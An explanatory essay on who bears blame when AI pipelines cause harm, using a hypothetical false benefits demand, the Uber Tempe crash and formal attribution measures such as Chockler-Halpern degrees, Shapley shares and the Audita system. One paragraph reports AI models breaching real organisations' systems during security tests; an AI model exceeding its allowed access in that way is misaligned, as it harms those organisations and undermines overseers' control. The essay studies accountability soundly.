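Before the office sent its first demand, somebody should have asked whether earnings were steady. Seven parties contributed to the warehouse worker's letter, and each can explain why asking was someone else's responsibility. Each explanation has some merit, and anyone who heard only one would probably accept it.

### The excuses in the benefits office

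Each party's best defence denies at least one of the conditions for blame:

| Party | Defence | Condition denied |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model supplier | "We had never heard of this office." | Knowledge |
| Vendor of the document reader and letter writer | "We copied the payslips correctly and stated the sum clearly." | Wrongdoing |
| Matcher's vendor | "Her income for the year was $26,000." | Wrongdoing |
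| Estimator's vendor | "We didn't know whose earnings the office would put through it." | Knowledge |
| Integrator | "We did what the contract asked." | Wrongdoing |
| Office | "We bought tested products and paid experts to connect them." | Knowledge |
| Clerk | "All I had was a name and an amount." | Knowledge and control |

The base-model supplier is the easiest to excuse. Its model runs inside the document reader and the letter writer, which did none of the arithmetic, so it contributed only some wording to the harm.

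The estimator's vendor says it didn't know how its customer would use the product, which is normal in the industry. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe how large companies rent out AI models over the internet. These companies charge per request, often under standard contracts, and make few checks, if any, on who the customer is or what the customer intends. Each firm can see only a short way along the supply chain, a limit the paper calls the accountability horizon. The chain also keeps changing, so what a vendor learns by asking careful questions may be out of date within months.

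The clerk can hold back any letter, but control, as Fischer and Ravizza understood it, involves responding to reasons, and she is given no reason to hold back one letter rather than another. Suppose she has 200 names on her list and 20 of those people owe nothing. If she held back 20 letters at random, she would on average stop two false demands and 18 correct ones, and would have to explain this to her manager. She could stop all the false demands by holding back all 200 letters, but only for about a day, until her manager intervened.

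The integrator's contract is quite a good defence against a complaint from the office. It is weaker against the claimant, who never signed it or agreed that the integrator owed her only clean data.

The office's excuse is the weakest. It had the estimator's specification, which prescribes the division by 26, and it deals every day with people who have lost their jobs. But the staff who read the specification may have worked in purchasing, while those who knew about claimants' lives worked at the counter. In that case no one in the office had both facts in mind, and the problem of many hands recurs inside one of the seven parties.

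### Whether every excuse can hold at once

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees at first doubted that a group can do harm with no responsible member. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), they thought that Thompson and the philosopher Philip Pettit had been "too quick" to find shortfalls in individual responsibility.

On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she is capable of responsibility, her action was a cause of the outcome, and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make her a cause. An action counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In the poisoned lake case, three people each pour a portion, and two portions are enough. A's portion and B's portion form a sufficient set, and A's is necessary to it, so A is a cause even though C also poured. She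 could have held back, and then she would certainly not have been a cause. The same goes for B and C, so all three are responsible, provided they knew what they were pouring.

This handles many, but not all, of the cases in which people say "it would have happened without me". Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to settle where, and there are two equally likely places. They choose differently and miss each other. Each friend had a one-half chance of missing the other at either place, so neither had a better alternative, and the failure to meet is a responsibility void.

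Two vendors who had to guess each other's data format would be in the same position. But vendors can ask each other, and if asking is a reasonable alternative, there is no void. Whether a void exists therefore depends heavily on which alternatives people are counted as having.

Philosophers disagree about the same issue in committees. In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) describe three people deciding whether to interview a candidate for an academic job. Their rule is to invite her if separate majorities think she is good at research, can teach, and will do her share of administration. Each member doubts her on a different criterion, so all three would turn her down. But she gets two votes out of three on every criterion, so the committee invites her. In a similar case, Pettit concluded that no member was responsible for the decision.

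Braham and van Hees replied in a 2011 paper, *Responsibility Voids*, that each member could have voted "no" on all three criteria. That would have been untruthful, but Braham and van Hees considered strategic voting a reasonable option in many committees. If it is an option, all three members are responsible. If it is morally forbidden, the prohibition creates what they call a normative void. They also described epistemic voids, in which everyone rules out what then happens because of a false but justified belief. They thought both kinds too unusual in committees to matter much.

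They have since become less sure about other settings, and rightly so. A vendor can't do what the strategic voter does, because a matcher that returned a false income to prevent a bad debt would be a defective product. But the vendor can attach a warning, which removes the normative void. Epistemic voids are harder to remove. The matcher's vendor believed that whoever used a yearly total would know how to use it. Such beliefs are common in a supply chain, because a vendor can see little beyond its own customer. Whether the vendor can be blamed depends on whether its belief was justified.

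Duijf and Van De Putte agree that the interview committee can't produce a void if its members may vote untruthfully, but they prove that other procedures based on criteria still can. A procedure can't produce a void if, roughly, each criterion always counts in the same direction. Software doesn't always meet this condition. In the photo-captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied, for example, some correct verbs led to worse captions. By analogy, a supplier in such a system may be unable to tell whether improving its component would make a harmful result more or less likely, and then it has no clearly better alternative.

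### What the theorems establish

Can an organisation arrange its decisions so that voids never occur? Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, prove that it can, but only at a price. They define three properties that a procedure for combining people's choices might have:

- It is dictatorial if one person can force any outcome she likes, whatever the others do.
- It is complete if at least one person is always responsible for every feature of the outcome.
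- It is uniform if everyone who is responsible for some feature of the outcome is responsible for exactly the same features.

By the theorem, any procedure that is both uniform and complete must be dictatorial. People who share a decision must therefore accept that responsibility may have voids or may be fragmented, with different people responsible for different features of the result.

Their example of fragmentation is a hiring committee that ties between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice helped to create the tie and could have voted for Charlie, so she is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist. She is not responsible for the appointment of a man, because voting for Alice was the best way to avoid that. The member who voted for Charlie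 is responsible for the appointment of a man, but not for the appointment of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the appointment.

The theorem shows only that some possible run of a shared procedure ends in a void or in fragmentation, not how often this happens. It assumes that everyone involved is capable of responsibility, knows the relevant facts about the decision and has only reasonable alternatives. It also treats almost any set of possible outcomes as a feature worth asking about, although Braham and van Hees say the proof doesn't need all of them.

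Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids, and fragmentation describes the benefits office fairly well. One could hold the estimator's vendor responsible for the sum, the letter writer's vendor for the confident wording and the office for the lack of any check. But each can then admit to something much smaller than sending a false demand for $5,200. Braham and van Hees recognise this danger. Someone has to weigh the features against each other, and people who want to escape blame can dispute every weighing.

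Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a stricter definition, under which a person is responsible for an outcome only if at some point she had a strategy that was certain to prevent it. Suppose that four officials must approve a payment in turn and the first refuses. She could not have guaranteed the payment, since the other three might have refused it later, so under this definition nobody is responsible for the claimant going unpaid. Under Braham and van Hees's definition the first official is responsible, because approving would have made her less likely to be a cause. Braham and van Hees's definition seems better for assigning blame, while the stricter one is more useful for finding out who had the power to settle a matter.

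With it, Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure with two possible outcomes, in which everyone can see what has happened so far, leaves no responsibility gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". This means that however the decision unfolds, it reaches a point where one person can settle the outcome either way. In one of their examples, a dean may decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, who vote by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee an outcome, but the dean could have decided the matter either way, so she is responsible for whatever the committee does. The head of a benefits office who could decide a case herself but sends it through the pipeline is in much the same position.

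The clerk also appears to be such a dictator, since she can release or withhold each letter. But she can't see what happened before the letter reached her. Naumov and Tao discuss a game in which Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob draws one. One of the straws would always give Bob the result he wants, but he doesn't know which, and it would be odd to blame him for drawing the other. They therefore hold a person responsible only if that person knew which strategy would work. If the clerk's task is to release true demands and stop false ones, she is in Bob's position 200 times a day, choosing without knowing which option is correct.

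### The gap that learning machines add

Responsibility voids arise from the way people divide a decision. A "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004, can arise even with one manufacturer and one machine. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) summarises his argument that manufacturers ordinarily answer for defects in their products, but can't foresee how an autonomous algorithm will behave and so lack the control that responsibility requires. On this argument, society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

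*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), a survey of the debate, quotes Matthias's example of a system that learns to recognise lung cancer in images of cells. Its makers have taken great care that it won't miss a cancer and much less care over false alarms, which can cause patients serious distress and expense. The example is slightly odd evidence for a responsibility gap, because the makers decided where to take less care and could explain that decision.

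Matthias's argument hardly applies to the warehouse worker's case. The estimator doesn't learn, and anyone can work out its output by hand. Her letter surprised people because of how the system's parts combined.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose view Da Silva also reports, would probably not call her case a responsibility gap. He thinks a gap exists only when something with at least minimal agency does an act for which no one is responsible, and a human who had done the same would have been responsible. Four bounded services run by a fixed program don't look like even a minimal agent. His comparison with a human is still useful. A caseworker who billed the woman while her payslips lay on the desk would plainly be at fault, and the office replaced that caseworker with an arrangement in which nobody looks at the payslips.

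Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four gaps and that writers who concentrate on blame miss most of the problem. In Da Silva's account, the gaps are these:

- A culpability gap, when there is no one to blame.
- A moral accountability gap, when people become less able to reflect on their own conduct or explain other people's. The clerk cannot explain the letters she releases.
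- A public accountability gap, when people cannot get reasons for what was done to them. The office's complaints department, which only forwards questions, leaves claimants in this position.
- An active responsibility gap, when people do not understand how their own actions relate to what the technology does. The matcher's vendor doesn't know that its yearly totals turn into debts.

Da Silva objects that these problems have different causes and need different remedies. Requirements to make AI explainable may improve public accountability without narrowing the culpability gap. He seems right, but the four gaps can still make each other worse. If the office had printed its calculation in every letter, the woman might have noticed the wages she never earned in the second half of her year, and the staff who answered her would have had to explain them.

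### Reasons to doubt that nobody is left

The philosopher Peter Königs, writing in 2022, doubts that there is much of a gap to worry about. Da Silva reads him as saying that the gap is an illusion, because present AI systems do not act independently of the people who make and use them, and because a developer or user has usually been reckless or malicious when these systems do harm. Daniel Tigard thinks that practices such as giving reasons can deal with some apparent gaps in blame. John Danaher accepts that gaps exist and welcomes some of them, because a machine can spare people the burden of tragic choices, in which every option does serious harm. The office can't use Danaher's argument, because it had a correct answer available in the woman's payslips.

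Königs's claim seems too strong for the office if he requires recklessness. A reckless person knows of the danger and ignores it, and the people in the office may not have known. It is more plausible that somebody was negligent, meaning that she failed to take the care one could reasonably expect of her. Ignorance does not excuse a person who should have known better, and a firm that joins four products and sends the result to thousands of people should find out what it has made.

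The integrator could easily have run a test by taking 20 of its old cases at random and working out by hand what each person owed. Even if only one claimant in five had uneven earnings, the sample would include at least one of them about 99 per cent of the time. The test would probably have taken a caseworker two or three days and stopped the whole scheme.

The vendors also seem less innocent in their ignorance than they first appear. Cobbe and colleagues argue that large providers try to structure their supply chains to keep control and commercial advantage while reducing their legal risk. A vendor that prefers not to learn what its customers do has at least partly chosen its ignorance. The estimator's vendor could have asked one question before the sale, or put one sentence about steady earnings on the first page of the manual.

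Some legal theorists doubt that people deserve blame for risks they never thought of. H. L. A. Hart answered that a person who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to take care can be at fault for not doing so, even if she never thought of the risk. If Hart is right, the integrator and the office are both to blame for the false demand, and the estimator's vendor probably shares some of the blame.

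The reply has limits. Negligence presupposes a duty, and the integrator will say that the office had the duty to test the whole system, while the office will say that it hired the integrator to do that. Here both had good reason to test, so neither can avoid blame by saying the duty was the other's. With 30 small suppliers and no main contractor, it would be much harder to say who should have tested, and the question would become whether the suppliers had a duty to organise. Some interactions would also go undetected in any reasonable testing, and an engineer who tested diligently but missed a one-in-a-million combination of inputs has not been negligent.

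The amount of blame may also not match the harm. Da Silva reports that Sebastian Köhler and his co-authors count it as a gap when people are accountable but not to the degree that seems fitting. Skipping three days of tests is a fairly common lapse, and it is hard to see how blame for it could match the wrong done by 10,000 false demands. Perhaps it doesn't need to, and people may want more blame than the contributors deserve.

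Fault may be hard to prove even when it exists, because the vendor holds the best evidence of what it knew. In *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*, van Hees starts from cases in which some people are responsible but others lack the information to identify them, and looks for procedures that would reveal the truth. Someone may also be answerable when nobody is at fault, as when a person having a seizure slaps someone. Kiener (2024) takes the same view of Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck.

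### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. One employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such accidents, published its report in 2019. It reconstructed the last few seconds as follows:

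1. About 5.6 seconds before the impact, the system detected Herzberg. It classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. At each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The designers had made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.
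2. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such situations, in case of a false alarm. It gave Vasquez no warning during that second.
3. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving, to keep the two from interfering with each other. It had also reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one some months earlier.

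Each of these decisions had a reason. Braking hard for false alarms is dangerous, and so is letting two systems control the brakes at once. But both decisions left the human driver as the main protection against a collision, and Vasquez was looking at her phone for much of the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

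The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency, and traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. It also mentioned Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These findings about causes do not settle who was to blame. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) report that NHS England has advised its investigators to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. They consider that a mistake, since nobody can understand an accident without talking about causes.

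Only one person faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez and Uber's managers and engineers can all be blamed for the crash in Tempe, so there was no responsibility void. Vasquez had a simple task, knew why it mattered and could have done it. Unlike her, the managers and engineers had time to think about their decisions. They relied on a lone human to watch an almost uneventful road for hours, which people are known to do badly, and then designed a system that would warn her a fifth of a second before an impact.

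### The moral crumple zone

People in Vasquez's position tend to take the blame for failures they had limited control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this can protect the automated system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash. Her main examples were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

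Tempe only partly fits the idea of the crumple zone, because Vasquez had more control than the idea suggests and used it badly. The idea explains why the blame stopped with her, but it does not establish that she was innocent. Porter and colleagues argue more generally that keeping a human in the loop, a common remedy for responsibility gaps, can itself expose the nearest operator to unfair blame. They cite concerns about this in driving, defence and healthcare. Having a role with duties is not enough for blame, and they regard punishing someone who meets no further condition as scapegoating.

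The benefits clerk is a clearer case than Vasquez. A driver can see a pedestrian by looking up, but the clerk sees only a name and an amount, however carefully she looks. Her presence also lets the office tell claimants that a person releases every letter, which is true but makes the process sound much safer than it is. If a newspaper reported the warehouse worker's case, the office might well respond first by retraining the clerk.

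### Where people in the industry place responsibility

David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). They asked about guidelines for responsible AI, which typically tell engineers to consider how their systems might do harm. The engineers often didn't think this was their job, or that they had the power or ability to do it. Many saw their work as one module in a chain and expected the person before or after them to deal with its consequences.

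This working habit follows the same reasoning as the estimator vendor's excuse. Widder and Nafus see it as more than evasion, because modular design is meant to let people work without knowing about the whole system. They criticise guidelines that assume an engineer can see and control everything, and suggest starting from the relationships she has, including those with the people directly before and after her in the chain. For the estimator's vendor, that might mean a conversation with the matcher's vendor about what "income" means. Interviews with 27 people can't establish how common the attitude is, but they suggest that "I did my part" is often a sincere belief.

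*Many hands make many fingers to point*, by Stephen Slota and his colleagues, reports on 26 interviews with people in AI research, law and policy. The interviewees said that different people design, deploy and regulate a system, which makes it hard to hold any of them accountable. Slota and his colleagues also worried that people affected by a system may know too little about how it works to challenge it. They concluded that accountability depends partly on building systems that people can question and correct during use. A claimant who could see the estimator's fortnightly figures would have less need to find out which of seven parties was to blame.

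Between July and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. These models were general agents, so the incidents are only loosely comparable with a failure in a pipeline of narrow services. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the tests in Anthropic's cases were misconfigured (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A misconfigured test is somebody's mistake, whether a laboratory or an outside testing partner set it up, so the models' unpredictability does not by itself mean that nobody is responsible. Both laboratories later paused some of their own training, and Anthropic also halted its external cyber evaluations. By taking such steps, a laboratory can accept a duty to prevent a repetition before anyone has settled how to divide the blame.

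## Tracing an outcome to its components and dividing responsibility by degree

Anyone settling the dispute between the benefits office and its suppliers must first find out which contributions affected the false demand, and by how much. Computer scientists call this attribution. It requires a causal model, which describes how each output depends on its inputs, and a record of what each component passed to the next. The result is a list of the contributions that caused the outcome, usually with a number for how much each one mattered.

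### The record and the model

The record of the warehouse worker's case might have four entries: documents entered, income $26,000, overpayment $5,200, letter produced. Anyone with these entries and the estimator's program can reproduce the $5,200 figure. But Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, points out that many logs contain enough to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether the process was appropriate. To support that judgment, the record also needs the data available at the time, the version of each model, the thresholds and any human override. In this case, it would also have to show that the estimator never received the payslip dates.

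Solozobov divides the necessary information into six groups. He estimates that a system of fixed rules supplies five of them automatically, while a system of AI agents that delegate work to one another supplies none completely. These figures come from his own analytical scheme, not from measurements of working systems. They still seem plausible for the office, where the estimator and the orchestrator are fixed programs whose part in an outcome is easy to log. He expects gaps where a statistical model meets a rule, because separate subsystems log the two in different formats and keep the logs for different lengths of time. The office has three vendors and an integrator, each with its own logs.

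A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, an equation that gives its value from the others. The estimator's equation subtracts $200 from the fortnightly income, halves the result, and multiplies by the number of fortnights on benefit. An investigator can change one variable, leave the rest alone and work out what would have followed. The woman earned nothing in the fortnights when she claimed, and if the estimator had used that figure, the overpayment would have been zero. Bounded services often suit this method because a fixed program always gives the same output for the same input. A language model may give different outputs for the same input, in which case the investigator has to run it many times and compare frequencies.

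### The degree of responsibility

The simplest test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test fails when there is a backup, as in the poisoned lake, where any two of the three portions were enough. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), use a looser test, which counts a contribution as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some set of other changes to the situation. Further conditions exclude changes that create a dependence where there was none. Chockler and Halpern give each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on it, and give anything that is not a cause a degree of 0.

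In an election that ends 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive without any other vote changing, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each scores 1/6. At 1001–0, each scores 1/501. Scoring by degree partly addresses van de Poel and Sand's worry that a test based on possible scenarios makes almost everyone responsible, because a contribution that matters only in a remote scenario gets a very low score.

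Three features of the office's system contributed to the warehouse worker's letter. The matcher returned a yearly total without fortnightly figures, the office demanded money before asking for payslips, and the clerk's screen did not show the calculation. If correcting any one of these would have stopped the demand, each was decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1. The degrees add up to 3 and need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of a total.

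A second claimant draws benefit all year and earns $200 a fortnight from a steady part-time job. That is exactly the current limit, so he too owes nothing. The matcher assigns him the wages of a stranger with the same name, $26,000 a year, and the estimator still uses last year's limit of $150. Either fault alone would have produced a false demand. The wrong match becomes decisive only if an investigator supposes that the estimator had the right limit. That is one change, so the wrong match scores 1/2, and the old limit scores 1/2 by the same reasoning.

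These scores depend on how one describes the outcome. The second claimant received a demand for $11,050. The wrong match alone would have produced a demand for $10,400, and the old limit alone one for $650. Both faults were therefore necessary for a demand of exactly $11,050, and each scores 1. The claimant presumably cares more about getting a false demand at all than about the exact sum, but someone has to choose how to describe the outcome before calculating the scores.

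The degree of responsibility also depends on which variables the model includes, and the definition doesn't determine which model is right. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. A model that includes only the throws gives each of them 1/2. If the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy gets 0. Suzy then gets 1, or 1/2 if the investigator refuses to consider a case in which Billy throws and misses, since his aim is perfect.

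Even so, Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. Engineers can also use it before anything goes wrong, to see how much backup a component has. A component with a degree of 1 for the system's working has no backup. If any one of three components can keep the system working, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system survives the failure of any two.

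### Shares that add up to one

The usual way to calculate the shares an insurer needs to divide a bill is a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. The method uses every possible order in which the faults could occur one at a time. In each order, one fault turns a harmless situation into a harmful one. A fault's Shapley share is the fraction of orders in which it does this.

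The warehouse worker's three faults can occur in six orders. All three are necessary, so the outcome occurs only when the last one does. Each fault is last in two of the six orders, so its share is 1/3. The second claimant's two faults can occur in two orders, and the outcome occurs as soon as the first one does. Each is first in one of the two orders, so its share is 1/2.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), which proposes a measure based on Shapley's, describes a case in which the degree misses something. It has three players, and the first and third together, or the second and third together, could have changed the outcome. All three have a degree of 1/2, although the third belongs to both pairs. The office could produce such a case by giving the clerk a panel for warnings. A false demand stops only if she reads the panel and at least one of two vendors has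 put a warning on it. One morning neither vendor has, and she doesn't read it anyway. Each needs one other change to become decisive, but the clerk's share is much the largest:

| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Three faults, each necessary | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Two faults, each sufficient | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Three portions in the lake, any two sufficient | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
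| Unread panel and two missing warnings | 1/2 each | Clerk 2/3, vendors 1/6 each |

The two measures agree in the second row, but they measure different things. The degree measures how close a contribution came to being decisive, so an engineer who sees a score of 1 knows that fixing this one thing would have prevented the outcome. The Shapley share measures a contributor's responsibility relative to the others in the same model. Suppose the investigator adds two more necessary contributions to the warehouse worker's case, the estimator's division by 26 and the integrator's failure to test for uneven earnings. The three original shares fall from 1/3 to 1/5, while their degrees stay at 1. A supplier that expects to pay according to its share therefore has a reason to get as many other contributors as possible added to the model.

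Shapley's method can also divide an amount of money. The wrong match accounts for $10,400 of the second claimant's $11,050 and the old limit for $650, whichever error is counted first. The matcher's share of the money is therefore about 94 per cent, although its share of responsibility for there being any false demand was half.

### What each party expected and what care would have cost

Neither measure depends on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore also define a degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by their probability. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has a live bullet but not whose it is. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if the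 clerk knows that 20 of her 200 letters are false but not which ones, her degree of blame is 1/10 for every letter she releases, including the correct ones.

The degree of blame can depend heavily on whose expectations are used to calculate it. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects has a degree of blame of 0 by her own expectations. By the expectations she would have had after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure, it may be close to 1. Chockler and Halpern leave the choice to be argued in court. The estimator's vendor, which says it didn't know whose earnings the office would put through its product, is relying on its own expectations at the time. The claimant's lawyer would argue for the expectations the vendor would have had if it had made inquiries.

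Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include the cost of acting differently in their measure of blameworthiness. For each alternative, they calculate how much it would have reduced the probability of the bad outcome and multiply that by (N − c)/N, where c is the alternative's extra cost and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, the reduction in probability is 1, but the cost can bring Bob's blameworthiness close to 0.

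This example uses invented figures for the integrator and the clerk. Before the launch, the integrator should have thought it 30 per cent likely that the untested system would send false demands, and a three-day test would have removed nearly all of that risk. The clerk has heard about the complaints and is almost certain that her list contains false demands. She can be sure of stopping them only by holding back the whole list, but she would then lose her job, which is worth 200 days' pay to her. If N is 210 days, the integrator scores about 0.30 (0.30 × 207/210) and the clerk about 0.05 (1 × 10/210). If N is 2,100 days, the integrator's score hardly changes, but the clerk's rises to 0.90.

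So the choice of N decides which of them is more to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the size of the reduction is somewhat subjective. The formula is still useful because people often excuse their actions by saying they feared losing their jobs, and anyone who applies it has to state how much weight they give to such costs.

Groups cause a more serious difficulty, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate with fishermen who together exhaust a stock of fish. If each justifiably believes that the others will overfish, holding back would make almost no difference, so each has very low blameworthiness. Their individual scores may add up to much less than 1, even though the group scores close to 1 because it could easily have saved the stock. This resembles the responsibility void in numerical form. Vendors could be in the same position if each has good reason to believe that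 nobody downstream would read its warning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggested that Chockler and Halpern's measures might help divide the group's score among its members, but left the question to further research.

### How well language models find the culprit

These calculations assume that the investigator already has a correct causal model. When a team of AI agents fails, investigators usually have only a log, and researchers have tried asking a language model to read it. In 2025 Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues published the Who&When dataset, a test of this ability with 184 logs. The model must name the agent responsible for the failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that the best methods at first named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

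Du and Chen repeated the test with three ways of reading a log and added a version of their own system, Audita, that also works from the log alone:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| Step by step | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| Repeatedly halving the log | 41.8% | 33.7% |
| Audita, from the log alone | 40.8% | 32.1% |

The best figure for steps is more than twice the original, but about two in three answers are still wrong. All four rows are results with Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

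The test also allows only one component to be held responsible, and a stronger model would not fix that. Du and Chen found that in 58.7 per cent of the logs, an agent assigned to check or coordinate stayed silent during the decisive error, but a different agent was labelled as responsible. No single component was responsible for the warehouse worker's letter, so the test has no right answer in that case.

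### Audita

Du and Chen designed Audita for machines that work together under AI control, such as warehouse robots, but the method applies to any set of components that exchange messages. It has five steps:

1. Each component signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. A recorder seals the messages so that anyone can detect a later change.
2. When an outcome occurs that the operator has defined as adverse, Audita follows the citations backwards and discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome.
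3. It grades what remains with a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree. Failing to send a required message counts as a contribution.
4. It reruns the incident without each supposed cause, and drops the cause if the outcome does not become less likely.
5. For each party it reports on the four elements of negligence: duty, breach, causation and harm.

The main test used a team of language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen deliberately introduced faults and measured how far each method's scores were from the correct ones, with 0 as a perfect result. The error was 0.589 for a language model reading the whole log, 0.223 for Shapley shares and 0.159 for Audita, which had no access to the right answers to the problems. Du and Chen report that a solver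 and the aggregator were both causes in 95 to 98 per cent of incidents in their three sets of cases, although one of their counts, 43 out of 47, is only 91 per cent.

But Du and Chen calculated the correct scores from Chockler and Halpern's degree and the registered duties, which is also how Audita calculates its scores. The test therefore shows that Audita applies this standard accurately, not that the standard is right. Some of the error they record for Shapley shares may arise only because those shares measure something else. With the weakest of the three models they tried, Shapley shares came closer to the standard than Audita did.

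Audita also made no errors on a set of simulated accidents, whose patterns Du and Chen took from 42 public records of real robot accidents. Its result on 300 accidents that were nobody's fault is more persuasive. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, while the language models gave a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed "none" as an answer. An office that asked a chatbot who was responsible for a false demand would probably get a name even if no one was at fault.

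Du and Chen have not yet tried Audita on physical robots or on systems in commercial use. Audita needs to rerun an incident exactly. This is often impossible when a supplier hosts the model, and Audita can then give only statistical support. The search time roughly doubles with each additional candidate, from just under a second for 8 to about a minute for 14, which would be fast enough for the office. A party with valid signing keys can also make an innocent party an actual cause of the harm. Du and Chen did this in all 600 of their trials, although Audita never found the innocent party culpable.

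The office has a more basic problem: its important mistakes came before the first message. The estimator's vendor left the condition about steady earnings out of its specification, and the integrator chose what to test, months before the warehouse worker's name reached the matcher. Even a perfect record of every handoff would contain neither decision, so someone would have to add the contracts, the specifications and probably some phone calls.

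### The Accountability Horizon

Better records would not always help, if Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, are right. They claim to prove that above a certain level of machine autonomy, no acceptable division of responsibility among individuals exists. (Cobbe, Veale and Singh used the same phrase for how far a firm can see along its supply chain, which is a different idea.) An acceptable division has to satisfy four axioms:

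- Attributability: only those who affected the outcome have a share.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability that, given what they knew and did, they could have assigned to the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share is above some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only to systems with a feedback loop that includes both people and AI agents, such as when a doctor reviews an AI system's advice and her response changes what the system does next. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions, which represent how far it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and how far it forms its beliefs independently of that supervisor. They compare the lowest product among the AI agents in such loops with a threshold of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of people and AI agents in the smallest loop.

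The proof starts from outcomes that depend only on the members of the loop, so by attributability nobody else can have a share. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that because the AI agents are partly unpredictable, no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 minus the autonomy. Foreseeability limits each member's share to that probability. In a loop of three with an autonomy of 0.7, each share is at most 0.3, so the shares add up to at most 0.9. Completeness requires 1, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. For a loop of three, the shares fall short of 1 whenever the autonomy is above about 0.67.

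Attributability, foreseeability and completeness cannot all hold together, even without non-vacuity. Giving up any one of the three removes the contradiction. The theorem does not apply to Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, which can add up to 3 or to 1/2 and so do not satisfy completeness. The theorem also does not prevent a society from making someone answerable for an outcome she could not have foreseen, since doing so gives up foreseeability.

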